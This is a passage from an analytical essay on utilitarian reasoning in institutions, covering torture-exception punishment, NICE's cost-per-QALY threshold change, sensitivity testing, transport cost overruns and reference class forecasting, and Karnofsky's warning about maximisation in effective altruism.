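Some utilitarians have proposed that the law should punish anyone who tortures a suspect, even in a ticking bomb case. They accept that torture could be right if it were the only way to save millions of people. But they argue that an officer who believes millions will die should be willing to go to prison to save them, and that an officer who is not willing may not really believe it.

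Anyone who claims the exception faces punishment, which should deter officers who torture out of anger, on a weak hunch or to impress a superior. The threat of punishment doesn't correct an officer who is sincerely mistaken or has been lied to, and it may deter fanatics least of all. It also fails if the people who give the orders escape punishment. The CIA's interrogators after 2001 worked under almost the opposite arrangement, since government lawyers had assured them in advance that their methods were lawful.

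The problem of rule worship comes up again at the trial. If an officer really has saved a city, jailing him does little visible good, and a president who considers only his case has a utilitarian reason to pardon him. But if officers expect a pardon whenever they can tell a convincing story about lives saved, the threat of prison will deter them much less. The policy therefore needs courts and presidents who will punish someone they believe did the right thing. Supporters of an absolute ban on torture would also punish the officer, and could justify it more easily.

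### Inputs fixed in advance

Institutions can protect a calculation from manipulation by settling its inputs before anyone knows which option they will favour. NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service in England, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). These are years of life weighted by health, so living ten years at a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 adds two QALYs. The weights come from surveys in which members of the public judge how good or bad different states of health would be. NICE normally discounts costs and health benefits at 3.5 per cent a year, and it compares the cost per QALY gained with a standard range.

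Suppose a new drug costs £13,000 more per patient than the current treatment and adds 0.4 of a QALY:

£13,000 ÷ 0.4 = £32,500 per QALY

The company can't make the drug look like better value by choosing a lower discount rate or its own scale of health, because NICE fixes both. This prevents the company from trying several values for those inputs and publishing the best result, but it can still bias its estimate of how well the drug works.

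NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than two decades. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees also had to judge a medicine within that range on other factors, such as how innovative it was and how uncertain the evidence was. This gave them some discretion. NICE can also accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for drugs that treat ultra-rare diseases, because such drugs are hard to develop and test. A utilitarian who counted every healthy year equally would not pay ten times as much for a year just because the disease was rare.

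On 1 December 2025, NICE (2025) announced that the standard range would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The change took effect in April 2026 (NICE 2026). The drug in the example would have been too expensive under the old range but falls within the new one. The bottom of the range rose by 25 per cent, which reports often give as the overall increase, while the top rose by about 17 per cent.

Outside pressure does seem to have driven the change. NICE said in its announcement that the change was "designed to improve the operating environment for pharmaceutical companies". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* linked it to the trade agreement, which removed tariffs on medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*. *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, from the critical newsletter occamresearch,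 described the catalyst as a trade negotiation and not an "evidence-led review of opportunity cost", a study of what else the health service could have done with the money. There was an independent case for some increase, because prices have risen a great deal since 1999, but NICE did not make that case in its announcement.

A utilitarian would mainly ask what else the money could do. If hospitals could produce a QALY for £15,000 by hiring more nurses, paying £30,000 for one from a new drug would lose two QALYs to gain one. The change will probably add few approvals. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it assesses, around 70 a year, and expects to recommend three to five more, though that is roughly half of the six or seven it would otherwise reject.

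NICE had explained beforehand that it couldn't make the change without a direction from the health secretary, and the government proposed regulations to give the secretary the power to issue one. NICE's chief executive said it was right for the government to decide on health spending in a tax-funded service. A minister therefore has discretion over the threshold but can't use it to help one company's drug without making the same allowance for its rivals. The minister can still use it to help the whole industry, though critics can see the new numbers and object, as the newsletter did two days later.

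### Showing how much each assumption matters

Where nobody has fixed the inputs, analysts can at least show how much the result depends on them. In a sensitivity test, they change an assumption and recalculate the result. They can also report the break-even or switching value, such as the 12 per cent chance of a flood at which the town's wall began to rank above its clinic.

Suppose a city is considering a tram line that would cost £100 million to build. Its planners expect 3.5 million trips a year for 30 years, each worth £2 more than it costs to provide. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the net benefits of £7 million a year are worth about £129 million today.

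| Assumption | Cost, £ million | Benefits, £ million | Net benefit, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' forecast | 100 | 129 | +29 |
| Cost 20% higher | 120 | 129 | +9 |
| 20% fewer trips | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| Both | 120 | 103 | −17 |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the tram breaks even if costs run 29 per cent over budget, trips fall 22 per cent short of the forecast or the discount rate is about 5.7 per cent. A planner who could once hide a doubtful forecast now has to show that the result depends on it.

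But planners can use sensitivity tests to mislead. They could publish only the first three rows and truthfully say that the tram passed every test shown. They could also vary the discount rate but not the number of passengers. A sensitivity test doesn't reveal an effect that the analysts left out, such as the lost years of life in the Czech tobacco study. Publication helps most when critics have the time and expertise to recalculate the results, as they did when American officials changed the cost of carbon.

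The council also can't use a break-even value to estimate how likely the tram is to run 29 per cent over budget. To estimate that, it needs to know what happened to earlier projects.

### Lies and mistakes in transport forecasts

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion. They used the estimate available at the time of the decision to build and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects.

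| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Railways | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% |
| Roads | 20% |
| All projects | 28% |

An average railway overrun would therefore push the tram's costs above its benefits, even if it carried every passenger forecast. Conversable Economist's *infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) quotes later research showing that the kinds of project with large overruns also tend to have large shortfalls in benefits, so the two errors reinforce each other.

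Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying explained the overruns better than honest error. Forecasters had underestimated costs far more often than they overestimated them, and their errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Honest forecasters should err about equally often in both directions and improve with practice. The team also doubted that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for so long, especially when low estimates helped get projects approved and forecasters faced little punishment for being wrong.

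The most direct evidence came from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed people involved in American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" their forecasts, the same word Hare used for self-serving moral reasoning. One planner had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted the project built. Wachs admitted that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim to have proved that lying was the main cause.

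Selection could also produce one-sided errors without dishonesty. Suppose two possible tram lines would each cost £120 million, and honest engineers estimate one at £100 million and the other at £140 million. The council builds the one that looks cheaper, and it runs 20 per cent over budget. Nobody discovers that the other estimate was too high, because that line is never built. This could continue for decades, so a lack of improvement doesn't prove that forecasters are lying.

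A comment in Access Magazine, written soon after the 2002 study, argued that people who sincerely believed their low estimates outnumbered deliberate cheats. Flyvbjerg himself later gave this explanation more weight. According to Conversable Economist, Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) gives the root cause as planners' repeated underestimation of problems such as difficult ground, changing prices and complexity. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats optimism and deliberate misstatement as two causes that can operate together.

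Some of the misstatement had a utilitarian excuse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe forecasters who said they kept estimates low for the public's benefit, because contractors would waste a larger budget. Flyvbjerg's team replied that a false estimate can lead a government to build something that isn't worth the money, or to choose it over a better project. The forecasters had counted the savings from tighter budgets but not the losses from badly chosen projects.

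### Correcting forecasts with past projects

A council can correct a biased forecast without finding out whether the forecaster lied. Reference class forecasting, based on ideas from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has three basic steps. In the version that *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) applies, forecasters:

1. Find a set of similar past projects.
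2. Work out how far their results differed from the forecasts.
3. Compare the new project with that record and adjust its forecast.

If similar railways ran 45 per cent over budget on average, the council would raise the tram's estimated cost from £100 million to £145 million and reject it. But adding only the average overrun still leaves a large chance of going over budget. If railway overruns followed a bell curve with the spread that Flyvbjerg's team found, the council would have to add about 77 per cent to be 80 per cent sure of having enough money.

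*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that for most projects this method will be more accurate than planners' usual approach of forecasting from the project's own details. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) makes the same claim and illustrates it with a curriculum expert who gave a different forecast when asked about similar past projects. The reasoning is sound, but an anecdote is weak evidence, and much of this work comes from researchers who helped develop the method. A stronger test would use both approaches on many new projects and compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

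British experience shows that requiring planners to correct for optimism is not enough. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Treasury guidance from 2003 and transport guidance from 2006 told them to add an allowance for it. Edinburgh's tram still opened years late and far over budget. One case can't show whether the allowance was too small, officials applied it badly or the project was unlucky.

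Planners can also manipulate the correction in at least three ways. They can choose a favourable set of past projects. If they persuade the council that a tram resembles a road more than a railway, the correction falls to 20 per cent and the tram passes. They can also claim that their project is less risky than earlier ones, since the last step allows adjustments for such differences. Or they can lower the original estimate to offset the correction. Adding 45 per cent to an estimate of £85 million would give £123 million, and the tram would pass again.

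An independent body could choose the past projects and the size of the correction, much as NICE's rules fix the inputs for drug companies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommended financial, professional or even criminal penalties for forecasters whose errors were consistent or foreseeable. To be fair to honest forecasters, penalties should depend on their record over many projects, not on one bad result.

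### Karnofsky's warning about maximising

Unlike transport planners, who can eventually compare a forecast with the actual cost, people trying to do the most good often can't check their estimates against results. This was part of Holden Karnofsky's concern in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (September 2022). He argued that effective altruism tries to maximise something that nobody can reliably define or measure. Some of its followers think a future with more people would be better, and others think it would be worse. If everyone pursued their own answer without limits, they would have reason to treat one another as opponents.

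Karnofsky also worried that the community would be unusually full of deception even if 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory supported honesty and the other 20 per cent did not. He thought the dishonest minority might make honesty less worthwhile for everyone else. He believed effective altruists mostly avoided these problems because they were reasonable people with mixed values, not because their ideas protected them. He became less reassured after FTX collapsed two months later.

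One reader objected in the comments that the pressure on effective altruists already ran mostly towards moderation, because they want ordinary lives and don't want to seem strange. The same reader suggested that uncertainty about what is good may reduce the danger of maximising, because it makes people hedge. Others argued that someone who caused distrust and conflict would be maximising badly and should calculate better.

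Karnofsky had expected the last reply. He agreed that the behaviour he feared would probably be bad for almost any goal an effective altruist might have, but he doubted that anyone could make the case for restraint convincing enough to prevent it. He also pointed out that spreading a goal can be bad for the goal itself. This can happen if many of the people who adopt it calculate badly, even if ideal followers would not.

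Another reader, who worked in operations research, suggested a more exact form of moderation, in which people could choose the option with the best result in the worst plausible case, rather than the one with the best expected result. If the tram could produce anything from a loss of £17 million to a gain of £29 million, and a bus route would gain between £2 million and £6 million, they would choose the bus. The reader admitted that somebody still has to decide which cases are plausible. If a planner left out the case with both higher costs and fewer trips, the tram's worst result would be a gain of £3 million, and people would choose the tram instead.

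Moderation may stop some of the most extreme acts, but it is hard to enforce because nobody has said how much is enough. People can also use it as an excuse for giving nothing to strangers.

### The same advice for different reasons

Critics and defenders of utilitarianism often recommend the same conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even consequentialists who judge each act by its results usually tell people not to harm the innocent, steal, lie or break promises. This advice is close to Buterin's firm principles and Williams's disposition to hold back. Nearly everyone on both sides would tell the surgeon not to kill the patient and Bankman-Fried not to use the deposits.

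They disagree more when someone proposes changing the rules. A utilitarian has to consider evidence that a new exception would do good, so the rules are only as secure as the process for judging that evidence. Karnofsky had further protection because he thought honesty was good in itself as well as useful. He wrote that he would have trouble being fully comfortable with an argument for dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed good. A strict utilitarian who can't find the mistake in such an argument can only reply that people who reason this way are usually wrong.
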